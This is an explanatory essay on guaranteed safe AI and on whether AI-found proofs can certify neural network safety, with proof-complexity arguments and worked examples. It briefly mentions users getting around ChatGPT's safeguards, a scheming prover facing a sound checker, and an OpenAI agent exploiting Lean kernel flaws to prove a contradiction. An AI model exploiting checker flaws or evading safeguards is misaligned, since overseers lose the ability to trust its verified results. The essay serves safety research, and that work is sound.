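# AI-found proofs and the limits on proof length in neural network safety

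## The proposal to let AI find safety proofs, and the objection from proof length

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals under which people would accept an AI system only with a checkable guarantee that it meets a stated safety specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for several research agendas that share this aim. The paper criticizes current practice, in which developers mostly test their models before release and ask people to attack them. Such tests find particular failures, which the developer can repair, but when a test finds none, the testers may have missed some. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

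The proposals add three components to the AI system. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including the uncertainty about those effects. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In one of the paper's examples, a service that synthesises DNA to order, the world model relates molecular structure to disease. The specification requires the service to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxin, and the system has to verify for each sequence that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound.

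As Dalrymple and colleagues define it, a guarantee can be a proof certificate, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as the verifier uses more computation. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and automated attack tools are at levels 4 and 5. At level 8, the verifier can measure, after a finite run, how much of the space of cases it has not covered. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof is the special case where that bound is zero. Level 10 also requires that people can read and understand the proof.

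The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds work on this idea through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The agency's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that would let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified artifacts. A proof is only as good as its specification and world model, and Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody will soon have adequate ones for the most serious threats.

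### Finding a proof and checking one

People have verified an entire operating system kernel, seL4, but the proof took enormous effort even though the kernel is small. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed having AI produce such proofs, because a proof is easier to check than to find.

A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with the length allowed, so blind search quickly becomes hopeless. But a program can easily check a proposed proof by confirming that each step obeys the rules. The verifier for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise.

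AI has become good at searching exponentially large spaces. Tegmark and Omohundro point to AlphaZero, which learned to search the possible continuations of a game of chess or Go, and to the solvers that engineers use on logical formulas. They also expect AI systems to break proofs into parts. A blind search for a proof of length 2*n* would take about 2^(2*n*) steps, but splitting the proof into two lemmas of length *n* would reduce this to 2^*n* + 2^*n*, which is exponentially less.

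On their account, people therefore need to trust only the checker, the small program that accepts or rejects the proof, and not the prover, which may be a person, a solver or an AI system. AI may write the code and the proof, but not the checker. Whether the AI is scheming or honest then makes no difference, because it cannot get a false statement past a sound checker. The same principle underlies proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s for software that comes with a proof that it behaves as required. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the principle to the actions of AI agents, where an accepted proof establishes the required condition regardless of how it was found. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark calls this approach "vericoding". A person writes the specification, an AI system writes both the program and the proof, and the person runs a small proof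 checker.

Later results have supported the part of this argument about search. In 2023 its best evidence was a system from Meta that proved 82.6% of a collection of MetaMath theorems. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) recounts that in October 2026 OpenAI published about 720 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model that had worked on roughly four thousand problems. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a formal language with its own checker. OpenAI cautions that some of those without formal proofs could have errors, which is a reason to use a checker.

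Proof checkers can themselves have flaws. Kang and Kim also report that Lean's developers have had to repair its kernel, the component that checks proofs. One release fixed three flaws that AI-driven testing had exposed, and an OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two separate ways of proving a contradiction. If a checker accepts a proof of a contradiction, it can be made to accept a proof of any statement. The usual remedies are to keep the kernel small and to recheck each proof with an independent program, and they seem adequate as long as people apply them. The objection from proof length is meant to hold even if the checker is perfect and the prover is arbitrarily clever.

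### Safety claims, counterexamples and certificates

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed function that turns one list of numbers into another. It multiplies and adds the numbers using its weights and passes the results through layers of simple switching units. The most common unit in verification research is the ReLU, which computes max(0, *z*), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

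A safety claim about a network *f* is a statement that, for every input *x* in a given set *X*, the output *f*(*x*) lies outside a set *B* of forbidden outputs. A counterexample is an input in *X* whose output is in *B*, and one is enough to refute the claim. A certificate is a proof of the claim, written in a form that a program can check.

For example, a toy network might have one input *x* and two ReLUs, and output max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1). The input *x* = 2 disproves the claim that the output never exceeds 0.9 for *x* between −10 and 10, because the output there is 1. The output never exceeds 1, and we can prove this for the infinitely many inputs in that range by checking three cases. Below 0, both ReLUs are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on and the output is *x*. Above 1, both are on and the output is *x* − (*x* − 1), which is 1.

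A network with *k* units can have up to 2^*k* patterns of on and off units. For a hundred units that is about 10^30, and nobody could write out a proof that checked each one. A better proof might handle many patterns in one step. Whether such a proof always exists is a question for complexity theory, and it is easiest to understand in a setting without neural networks.

A host has forty guests, four large tables and a list of pairs who refuse to sit together, and claims that no seating plan can separate every pair. A single working plan would disprove this, and anybody could check it against the list in a few minutes. If the claim is true, there is no such plan to show, but there may still be a short proof. For example, if five of the guests all refuse to sit with one another, two of them must share a table, so no plan can work. With other lists, no short proof may be apparent, and the fallback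 is to check all 4^40 seatings, about 10^24 of them.

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by which answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. A problem is in NP if its yes-answers have such proofs, and in coNP if its no-answers do. "Is there a peaceful seating?" is in NP because a peaceful seating plan proves that the answer is yes. "Does every seating fail?" is in coNP because the same plan proves that the answer is no. "Is this network safe?" is like the second question, because a counterexample proves that the answer is no.

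In these definitions, a proof is "short" if it has polynomial size, meaning that its length is at most some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*⁵. An exhaustive list might need 2^*n* entries. If NP and coNP were the same class, every true claim that no peaceful seating exists, and every true safety claim in coNP, would have a short proof. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved that they do.

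### A proof that exists may still be too long to write

Several recent works argue that safety is impossible to certify, and some of them argue this from undecidability, which is a different obstacle from proof length. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. A certificate is quick to check, but the search for one may never end. He proves that anyone who watches long enough will catch every program that breaks a prohibition, but that no system of checkable certificates can clear every program that never breaks it. Kang and Kim add that a cleverer source of candidate proofs or attacks does not help, because it changes the order in which candidates arrive but not which questions a checker can settle.

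These theorems apply only when programs may run forever. A network that handles inputs of limited size in a fixed number of steps always finishes, and a computer can represent only finitely many such inputs. Undecidability therefore does not prevent checking the network, since trying every input would in principle be enough. Pérez-Acle himself shows that a time limit makes every rule checkable, though an always-correct checker must then run for essentially the whole limit on some programs. Even without a time limit, undecidability rules out a single procedure that sorts all programs into safe and unsafe, as Kang and Kim stress, but it does not show that any particular program lacks a proof.

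Tegmark and Omohundro rely on finiteness too. They invoke Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof in that theory, and they note that even the largest computer has a finite number of states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. For finite systems this seems right about whether a proof exists, but it puts no useful limit on the proof's length. Kang and Kim describe the fallback of checking every state. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2^*n* states, and checking them all would amount to a proof of safety. Nobody can do this even for a network that reads only small greyscale images, 28 pixels square with 256 shades, because the complete table of inputs has 2^6272 rows, a number with nearly 1,900 digits.

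Search effort and proof length are easy to confuse. Search effort is the computation a prover uses to find a certificate. Proof length is the size of the shortest certificate for the claim in a given proof system. A proof system is a fixed, efficiently checkable rule for what counts as a proof. It allows proofs only of true claims, and every true claim of the relevant kind has a proof in it.

Let *L* be the proof length. A prover that tries every string in order needs about 2^*L* steps. A highly intelligent prover may need hardly more than *L*, but it needs at least that many to write the proof down, and an ordinary checker needs at least that many to read it. Intelligence can therefore greatly reduce the search time, but it cannot reduce *L* once the claim and the proof system are fixed.

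A certificate can be short but hard to find. One of a thousand bits takes almost no time to write, but a blind search for it might go through 2^1000 strings, and a better prover could make that search feasible. If the shortest certificate has 2^100 symbols, however, a machine writing a billion billion symbols a second would need about 40,000 years to write it out, even if it knew from the start exactly what to write. The checker would need a similar amount of time to read it.

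This also qualifies the claim that checking is fast. The MetaMath verifier runs in time proportional to the length of the proof, so checking is fast only if the proof is short relative to the available resources. Length also limits the benefit of splitting a proof into lemmas. Two lemmas of length *n* are much easier to find than one proof of length 2*n*, but the prover must still write 2*n* symbols.

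### The objection in five premises

The objection needs more than the bare theorem about proof length. Set out in full it has five premises:

1. Safety claims about neural networks are coNP-hard to decide, which means that every problem in coNP translates efficiently into one about the safety of a network.
2. So, unless NP equals coNP, every proof system leaves some true safety claims about networks without a short proof.
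3. The system that people want to deploy is among those for which the relevant claim has no short proof.
4. Its developers fix the system first and look for the proof afterwards.
5. Assurance requires a written proof, which a checker reads in full.

If all five hold, AI-found proofs cannot assure the safety of that system, and a more capable prover will not change this.

The first two premises are mathematical. For the hardness of verification, Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because they ask whether a violating input exists. If the question is instead whether the network is safe, the same result puts the problem in coNP. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) states a version for AI policies, that verifying perfect safety is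 coNP-complete. Premise 2 then follows because short proofs for every true claim would put a coNP-hard problem in NP, which would make NP and coNP equal. It would be unwise to base a safety plan on the hope that they are equal.

The dispute is over premises 3 to 5, and people who cite hardness results do not always say how much their argument depends on those premises. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no universal procedure can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI system infallibly, completely and tractably. This conclusion concerns procedures that must work for every system, whereas someone about to deploy one system needs a proof only for that system.

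On premise 3, Großmann acknowledges that the hardness theorems are worst-case results and do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction in his own theorem arises in adversarially constructed programs rather than typical ones. This is only suggestive, because his theorem concerns unlimited running time and trained networks are nothing like random programs. Still, complexity theory shows only that some networks are hard to verify, so the claim that a particular network is hard to verify needs separate evidence.

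Premise 4 describes how companies build AI today, but they could build it differently. Kang and Kim recommend that developers design any system containing an agent so that they can prove it safe before deployment, as builders of verified software do. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful systems people deploy will not be neural networks. Without premise 4, premise 3 is much harder to defend, because the critic would have to show that no system useful enough to want has a short safety proof, and a developer could refute that by finding one.

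As for premise 5, the definition of guaranteed safe AI already allows kinds of assurance other than proof. If an autonomous car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, we can infer without a proof that its failure rate under the same conditions is probably below one in a million miles. *The Alignment Trap* claims that the problem remains hard even when one tolerates a small error rate, but its theorem covers only rates smaller than the smallest non-zero rate the system could have. That amounts to tolerating no failures, so the result does not apply to a tolerance of, say, one in a billion. The weakness of statistical assurance is that it depends on the test inputs resembling those the system will meet, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, and an adversary who chooses the inputs has every reason to look for the rare ones that cause failure.

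## Why some true safety claims have no short proof

Premise 1 holds because we can turn any logical formula into a small neural network that is safe exactly when the formula can never be true. Verifying networks is therefore at least as hard as recognising such formulas. Complexity theorists have studied the length of proofs about formulas since the 1970s.

A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables using "and", "or" and "not". We need only consider formulas that join clauses with "and". Each clause joins literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. An assignment chooses true or false for each variable, and it satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal in every clause true. A formula is unsatisfiable if no assignment satisfies it.

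The host's seating problem can be written in this form with 160 variables, one for each combination of guest and table. A variable is true if that guest sits at that table. For each guest, one clause requires a seat at one of the four tables. For each table and each pair of guests who refuse to sit together, another clause forbids both from sitting there. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the host's claim is true. Every other problem in NP can also be translated efficiently into satisfiability, which is why complexity theorists call satisfiability NP-complete. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete, meaning that it is both coNP-hard and in coNP.

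### From a formula to a network

Take a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses. The network has one input *x*ᵢ for each variable, which can be any number between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A literal has the value *x*ᵢ if it is the variable itself and 1 − *x*ᵢ if it is the negation. Let *s*ⱼ be the sum of the values of the literals in clause *j*. The network's output is

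*N*(*x*) = min(1, *s*₁) + … + min(1, *s*ₘ) − *m* + (|*x*₁ − ½| − ½) + … + (|*x*ₙ − ½| − ½).

A single layer of ReLUs can compute this, because min(1, *s*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *s*) and |*x* − ½| = max(0, *x* − ½) + max(0, ½ − *x*). It needs one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so the network is about as large as the formula.

Each clause adds at most 1, so after we subtract *m* the clauses contribute at most 0 in total, and exactly 0 only if every *s*ⱼ is at least 1. Each input term is also at most 0, and it is 0 only if *x*ᵢ is 0 or 1. When all the inputs are 0 or 1, *s*ⱼ counts the true literals in clause *j*. So *N* is never above 0, and it equals 0 exactly at the assignments that satisfy the formula. The safety claim "*N* is negative for all inputs between 0 and 1" is therefore true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, and any counterexample is a satisfying assignment.

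The input terms prevent fractional inputs from passing as satisfying assignments. If every clause has three literals and every input is ½, each *s*ⱼ is 1½, and all the clauses look satisfied whatever the formula is. The original reduction, in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), had this flaw. It included a component meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) showed that the component accepted every input between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with |*x* − ½| − ½, and Katz and his colleagues published a different repair. The network *N* is one that Sälzer and Lange used, shifted by a constant.

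As an example, take the formula (*x*₁ or *x*₂) and (not *x*₁) and (not *x*₂). It is unsatisfiable, since the last two clauses make both variables false and the first clause needs one of them to be true. The network gives these outputs at six of its inputs:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Clauses, minus 3 | Input terms | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
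| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| ½ | ½ | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| ¼ | 0 | −1 | −¼ | −1¼ |

Here a short proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs, which a table of examples cannot do. With *s* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, the output simplifies to min(1, *s*) − *s* − 2 + |*x*₁ − ½| + |*x*₂ − ½|. The first two terms sum to at most 0 and each absolute value is at most ½, so *N* is at most −1 everywhere.

The same bound of −1 holds for every unsatisfiable formula, provided that no variable occurs twice in a clause. Rounding each coordinate of any input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, gives an assignment that leaves some clause unsatisfied. All the literals in that clause round to 0, so the value of each one is the distance that its variable moved. If those distances add up to *d*, the clause contributes min(1, *d*) − 1 to *N* and its variables contribute −*d*, for a total of at most −1. No other term is positive. The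 network's maximum output is therefore either 0 or at most −1, so an analyst who tolerates an error of a quarter of a unit in the output still faces a coNP-hard problem.

### Why counterexamples are short

The reduction shows that deciding safety claims is at least as hard as any problem in coNP. The problem is itself in coNP only if every false safety claim has a short, quickly checkable refutation. This clearly holds for *N*, since a counterexample is a string of *n* zeros and ones. But networks in general take real numbers as inputs, and the only counterexamples might need an enormous number of digits. Katz and his colleagues proposed the input itself as the refutation but gave no bound on how many digits it might need.

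Sälzer and Lange closed this gap by using the pattern of on and off ReLUs instead, which takes one bit per ReLU. Once we fix the pattern, the network becomes a linear function. Standard algorithms can then check in polynomial time whether some permitted input produces that pattern and a forbidden output, because this only requires solving a system of linear inequalities. The longer version of their paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), adds that if such a system has rational coefficients and can be solved, it has a solution with polynomially many digits. So if there is a counterexample, there is a short one. This assumes that the network has rational parameters and that the specification consists of linear conditions with rational coefficients, as most specifications in verification research do.

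Verifying ReLU networks is therefore coNP-complete, even with one hidden layer and one output, as in *N*. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays hard if the weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that, with one hidden layer and one output, verification is coNP-hard for every input set that contains an open set. This includes any small box around one data point, which is the input set in a typical practical claim.

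Hard cases need many ReLUs, since we can go through all 2^*k* on/off patterns of *k* ReLUs in polynomial time when *k* is fixed. With a single hidden layer, hard cases also need many inputs. A thousand ReLUs in one layer divide a two-dimensional input space into at most 500,501 regions. The network is linear on each region, so a proof can handle them one at a time. With *d* inputs and *m* ReLUs, the number of regions is at most about *m*^*d*, which is polynomial in *m* for fixed *d* but exponential in *d*.

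### The Cook–Reckhow theorem

Premise 2 moves from the difficulty of deciding claims to the length of their proofs. The theorem behind it is about tautologies, formulas that are true under every assignment. The negation of a tautology is unsatisfiable, so proving a tautology is the same as proving that its negation is unsatisfiable.

We can make the earlier definition of a proof system exact for tautologies. A proof system is a program that reads a formula *f* and a string *z* and runs in time polynomial in their combined length. It must accept *f* with some *z* if and only if *f* is a tautology, and the strings it accepts with *f* are the proofs of *f*. The rules may come from a logic textbook, set theory or a method an AI system invents next year, and the proofs may have any length. A system is polynomially bounded if, for some fixed polynomial *p*, every tautology of size *n* has a proof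 of length at most *p*(*n*).

Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The relative efficiency of propositional proof systems*, asked how the length of the shortest proof grows with the size of the tautology. They proved that a polynomially bounded proof system for tautologies exists if and only if NP equals coNP, a result Reckhow (1975) had already stated in his doctoral thesis.

Both directions have short proofs. Suppose a polynomially bounded system exists. Then every tautology has short evidence that a program can check quickly, and non-tautologies have none, so recognising tautologies is in NP. That problem is coNP-complete, so every problem in coNP translates into it and is also in NP. For any problem in NP, the complement (the same problem with yes and no exchanged) is in coNP and so in NP, which puts the original problem in coNP. NP and coNP are therefore equal.

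Now suppose that NP equals coNP. Recognising tautologies is in coNP, because an assignment that makes a formula false is short evidence that it is not a tautology. The problem is therefore also in NP. This means that some program quickly checks short evidence for every tautology and accepts no evidence for any other formula. That program is a polynomially bounded proof system.

The only fact about tautologies that the argument uses is that recognising them is coNP-complete. *Circuit complexity, proof complexity, and polynomial identity testing (2014)* therefore states the theorem for any coNP-complete problem, and recognising true safety claims about ReLU networks is one. We can also see this directly from the reduction. If some proof system had a polynomial-size proof of every true safety claim, we could prove any unsatisfiable formula unsatisfiable by building its network *N* and giving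 the proof that *N* is always negative.

When a verifier finds a network unsafe, it can produce a counterexample, but traditionally it gave no evidence when it found a network safe. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended a verifier to produce a certificate in the safe case too. They note that a method for producing polynomial-size proofs for all safe cases would prove that NP equals coNP, and that this might be impossible.

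The checker in the Cook–Reckhow definition uses no random numbers. *The Cook-Reckhow definition (2019)* discusses variants with randomness and concludes that they substantially change the field's basic problems, so the theorem does not automatically cover them.

### What follows if NP and coNP differ

Assume that NP and coNP are different. Then for every proof system and every polynomial *p*, infinitely many true safety claims have no proof of length *p*(*n*) or less, where *n* is the size of the claim. If there were only finitely many such claims, a larger polynomial would cover them too, and the system would be polynomially bounded, which the assumption rules out.

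The assumption that NP differs from coNP is stronger than the more familiar assumption that P differs from NP, where P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If NP and coNP differ, then so do P and NP, because swapping the yes and no answers of a problem in P gives another problem in P. But P could differ from NP even if NP equals coNP. Every true safety claim would then have a short proof, though finding it might take exponential time, and a better prover would be most useful in that case. Hardness results that hold "unless P = NP" are therefore about the time needed to find a proof, and they do not support the objection from proof length.

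The theorem does not imply that the proofs are exponentially long, because a length can outgrow every polynomial and still be much less than exponential. One such length is *n*^(log log log *n*), with logarithms to base 2. If *n* is 10^11, for a network with a hundred billion weights, the machine from earlier that writes a billion billion symbols a second would need a little over four years to write a proof of that length. It would need about thirty million years to write a proof of length *n*³, which is polynomial. Whether a length is polynomial therefore doesn't determine whether a proof of that length is feasible to write, and the theorem gives no figure for the length of the shortest proof for one network of a given size.

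Cook and Reckhow observed in 1979 that the best known upper bound on the length of the shortest proof was exponential in every proof system, and complexity theorists still have no better bound. As far as anyone knows, the length could be anywhere from slightly more than polynomial to fully exponential. Researchers have proved exponential lower bounds for some proof systems without any assumption, but those bounds do not extend to all systems.

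The theorem also does not show how common the hard claims are. There could be infinitely many of them even if only one appeared for every million sizes. Proving that typical claims are hard (average-case hardness) requires separate assumptions.

No single true claim is hard for every proof system, because anyone can add that claim to a system as an axiom. The new system still proves only true claims, and it proves this one in a single line. This also works for an infinite family of true claims if a program can quickly recognise its members. Each proof system has its own hard claims, which a different system may prove easily. *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* recounts that Cook and Reckhow suggested finding hard tautologies for stronger and stronger systems. Adding a claim as an axiom is of little use to a developer, however. She can safely do so only if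 she already has good reason to believe the claim, and she wanted the certificate because she had no such reason.

### An assumption that gives exponential length

Concluding that some proofs must be exponentially long requires a stronger assumption, called the nondeterministic exponential time hypothesis. A nondeterministic procedure may guess a string and then check it. The hypothesis is that, for some constant *c* > 0, no such procedure running in time 2^(*cn*) recognises exactly the unsatisfiable formulas among those with *n* variables and three literals per clause.

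Every proof system gives us such a procedure, which guesses a proof and runs the checker. If the shortest proofs have length *L*, the procedure takes time *L*^*k*, where *k* depends on how fast the checker is. Under the hypothesis, *L*^*k* must exceed 2^(*cn*) for infinitely many formulas, so *L* must exceed 2^(*cn*/*k*). A standard lemma lets us restrict the argument to formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to *n*. The network *N* for such a formula has a number of ReLUs proportional to *n*, so in every proof system the length of its shortest safety proof is exponential in the number of ReLUs.

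The hypothesis is easy to confuse with the ordinary exponential time hypothesis, on which much of the literature on networks relies. Froese and colleagues define the ordinary version as the claim that no algorithm can decide in time 2^o(*n*), whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, whether such formulas are satisfiable. They derive from it that no algorithm can decide in time 2^o(*m* + *d*) whether a layer of *m* ReLUs with *d* inputs ever gives two different inputs the same output. Their bound limits algorithms that have to find the answer, so it would still hold if every correct answer had a short proof.

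Nobody has proved either hypothesis. The nondeterministic one implies that NP and coNP differ, so it is at least as likely to be false as that claim, and there is less evidence for it. The main reason to believe it is that in fifty years of work on proof systems, researchers have not found one with a better than exponential bound on proof length. Any argument that safety proofs for some networks must be exponentially long in every proof system relies on this hypothesis or a similar one.

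### Networks that run repeatedly

So far the network has run only once, but many systems apply the same network repeatedly. A controller, for example, reads a machine's state, acts, and then reads the new state. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a simple version, a ReLU network that turns four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones and takes its output as its next input. The network has width 4, meaning each layer has at most four units. A safety claim about it is that no starting point in a given region leads to a forbidden region within *T* steps.

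They prove that such a network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The simulation stores the machine's memory, a string of zeros and ones, as a base-4 fraction, writing each zero as the digit 1 and each one as the digit 3. The string 01 becomes 0.13 in base 4, which is 7/16. This encoding leaves a gap between the numbers that begin with 1 and those that begin with 3, so a ReLU network can read the first digit even though its output must vary continuously with its input.

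Almost no point in a region of ordinary shape is a valid code of this kind, yet a safety claim has to cover every point in the region. Bournez and colleagues solve this by using the fourth number as an alarm, which starts at zero, rises as soon as the simulation reads a digit other than 1 or 3, and never falls. The forbidden region contains only points where the alarm is zero, so an invalid starting point cannot produce a false counterexample.

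Their results are about whether a counterexample exists. Exchanging yes and no gives the following for safety claims:

| Limit on the number of steps | Deciding whether the claim is true | Consequence for proofs |
|---|---|---|
| *T* steps, each counted in the size of the claim | coNP-complete | Some true claims have no polynomial-size proof, unless NP = coNP |
| *T* steps, with *T* written as a numeral | coNEXP-complete | Some true claims have no polynomial-size proof, with no assumption needed |
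| No limit | Undecidable | In every sound system, some true claims have no proof at all |

The size of a safety claim depends on how we write the number of steps, *T*. A controller that acts ten times a second for a year takes about 315 million steps. If we count every step, the claim's size is at least 315 million, but *T* written as a numeral has only nine digits. NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, contains the problems whose yes-answers have evidence that a program can check in exponential time. coNEXP contains the problems whose no-answers have such evidence.

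When *T* is written as a numeral, we can show that no proof system gives every true claim a polynomial-size proof, without assuming that NP and coNP differ. Suppose one did. Then coNEXP would lie inside NP. Swapping yes and no answers, NEXP would lie inside coNP. But coNP is part of coNEXP, which would lie inside NP, so NEXP would lie inside NP too. Complexity theorists proved in the 1970s that this is false, since nondeterministic procedures can solve more problems when they have exponentially more time.

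When the number of steps is unlimited, some true claims have no proof of any length, as Pérez-Acle found for programs that may run forever. If every true claim had a proof, we could decide any claim by searching for a proof and a counterexample in parallel until we found one or the other. That is impossible because the problem is undecidable. This result depends on numbers with unlimited digits, so it does not apply to a real computer, which has finitely many states.

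Unrolling the repeated network for *T* steps gives an ordinary deep network, so verifying ordinary networks of width 4 with four inputs is also coNP-complete. Having few inputs therefore makes verification tractable for networks with one hidden layer but not for deep ones. Bournez and colleagues also show that networks of width 1 are easy to verify, and they leave the case of width 2 open. They extend the hardness result to networks of width 6 with smooth switching units such as tanh and GELU, in a version of the problem that allows some tolerance. There, a verifier must distinguish networks that can come within a distance δ of the forbidden region from networks that always stay more than 2δ away, and it may give either answer for networks in between.

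These constructions are very different from trained networks. To read the next digit, the simulation multiplies a number by 4, so tiny differences between inputs grow at every step. Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that the two higher levels of difficulty do not arise for networks that never increase the distance between two inputs. They also acknowledge that their worst-case analysis does not explain how verifiers perform on trained networks.

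### Transformers

Large language models are transformers, and the corresponding results for transformers depend heavily on how one idealises the model. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformer encoders, which read a whole input at once. They ask whether any input makes the encoder give a certain output, that is, whether a counterexample exists. This problem is undecidable for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study. An encoder finishes on every input, but it accepts inputs of every length, and no procedure can search through them all.

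Real systems use fixed-width arithmetic, in which every number has the same limited number of bits. Sälzer and colleagues show that this makes the problem decidable, because it limits what a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in the input. The problem is still very difficult. It is NEXP-hard in some of the settings they describe and in NEXP in others. In the NEXP-hard settings, the argument about controllers with *T* written as a numeral applies again, so some true safety claims have no polynomial-size proof, whether or not NP equals coNP. Counterexamples can also be very long in these settings. If short ones always existed, we could check them by running the encoder, and the problem would be in NP, which is impossible for a NEXP-hard problem.

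Deployed language models limit the number of tokens, or word fragments, in their input. If the limit is a million tokens, a counterexample is a prompt of at most that length, and we can check it by running the model. The safety claim is therefore back in coNP, provided that we count the limit toward the size of the problem. It is very likely coNP-hard too, because a transformer contains layers much like the one in *N*, and its attention mechanism can gather the bits of a prompt into one place if the arithmetic is precise enough. The reduction would be simpler, since each token can stand for exactly 0 or 1 and there are no fractions to exclude.

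A chatbot or an agent also reads its own output and continues from it, so each token it writes adds a step to the run. Bournez and colleagues compare their result with earlier work that found transformers can compute more as they write out more intermediate steps. Their proof does not cover attention, and they leave extending it to transformers as an open problem.

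## How proof length depends on the proof system

Each proof system has its own hard claims, so the length of a safety proof depends partly on which steps the checker accepts. Many neural network verifiers use only a few kinds of step. They look for a contradiction by linear arithmetic, and if they find none, they split an undecided ReLU into its on and off cases and try again. A certificate restricted to these steps can be exponentially long even when the claim has a proof of a few lines in another system.

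### A certificate made of cases

Isac and colleagues illustrate the format with a network that has two inputs and two ReLUs, one after the other. It computes

*b*₁ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, *f*₁ = max(0, *b*₁), *b*₂ = −2*f*₁, *f*₂ = max(0, *b*₂), *y* = *f*₂.

The claim is that the output *y* never lies between 0.25 and 0.5 when *x*₁ is between 2 and 3 and *x*₂ is between −1 and 1. The verifier assumes that a counterexample exists and tries to derive a contradiction. The relations in the network are linear equations except for the two ReLUs, and each ReLU becomes linear once we know its state. If it is on, then *b* ≥ 0 and *f* = *b*, and if it is off, then *b* ≤ 0 and *f* = 0.

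The certificate is a tree whose root splits on the first ReLU. The off case is already contradictory, so it becomes a leaf. The on case needs a second split, on the second ReLU, and both resulting cases are contradictory. The tree therefore has three leaves, and each must contain a proof that its case is impossible, which the checker can verify.

It does this with a list of coefficients, one for each equation, called a Farkas vector. The checker multiplies each equation by its coefficient and adds the results, which gives a single equation with zero on the right. It then works out the largest value that the left side could have, using the upper bound of every variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of every variable with a negative one. If that value is below zero, the equation cannot hold. In this example the equations are

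- *E*₁: *x*₁ − *x*₂ − *b*₁ = 0
- *E*₂: −2*f*₁ − *b*₂ = 0
- *E*₃: *f*₂ − *y* = 0
- *E*₄: *b*₁ − *f*₁ = 0, if the first ReLU is on
- *E*₅: *b*₂ − *f*₂ = 0, if the second ReLU is on

and the leaves are as follows.

| Case | Combination | Resulting equation | Largest possible left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU off, so *b*₁ ≤ 0 | −*E*₁ | −*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *b*₁ = 0 | −2 + 1 + 0 = −1 |
| First on, second off, so *f*₂ = 0 | *E*₃ | *f*₂ − *y* = 0 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
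| Both on, so *b*₂ ≥ 0 | −2*E*₁ + *E*₂ − 2*E*₄ | −2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − *b*₂ = 0 | −4 + 2 − 0 = −2 |

Isac and colleagues also assume some bounds on the hidden values. One of these, *b*₁ ≤ 0.5, contradicts the inputs before any split, since *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at least 1. The proof in the table works without these bounds.

Farkas's lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, there is a vector that proves it. A leaf therefore needs only one number per equation, and the length of the certificate depends mainly on the number of leaves, which can be as high as 2^*k* for a network with *k* undecided ReLUs. The checker confirms that the two children of each node are the on and off cases of one ReLU, and it checks the sum at each leaf, using only multiplication, addition and comparison.

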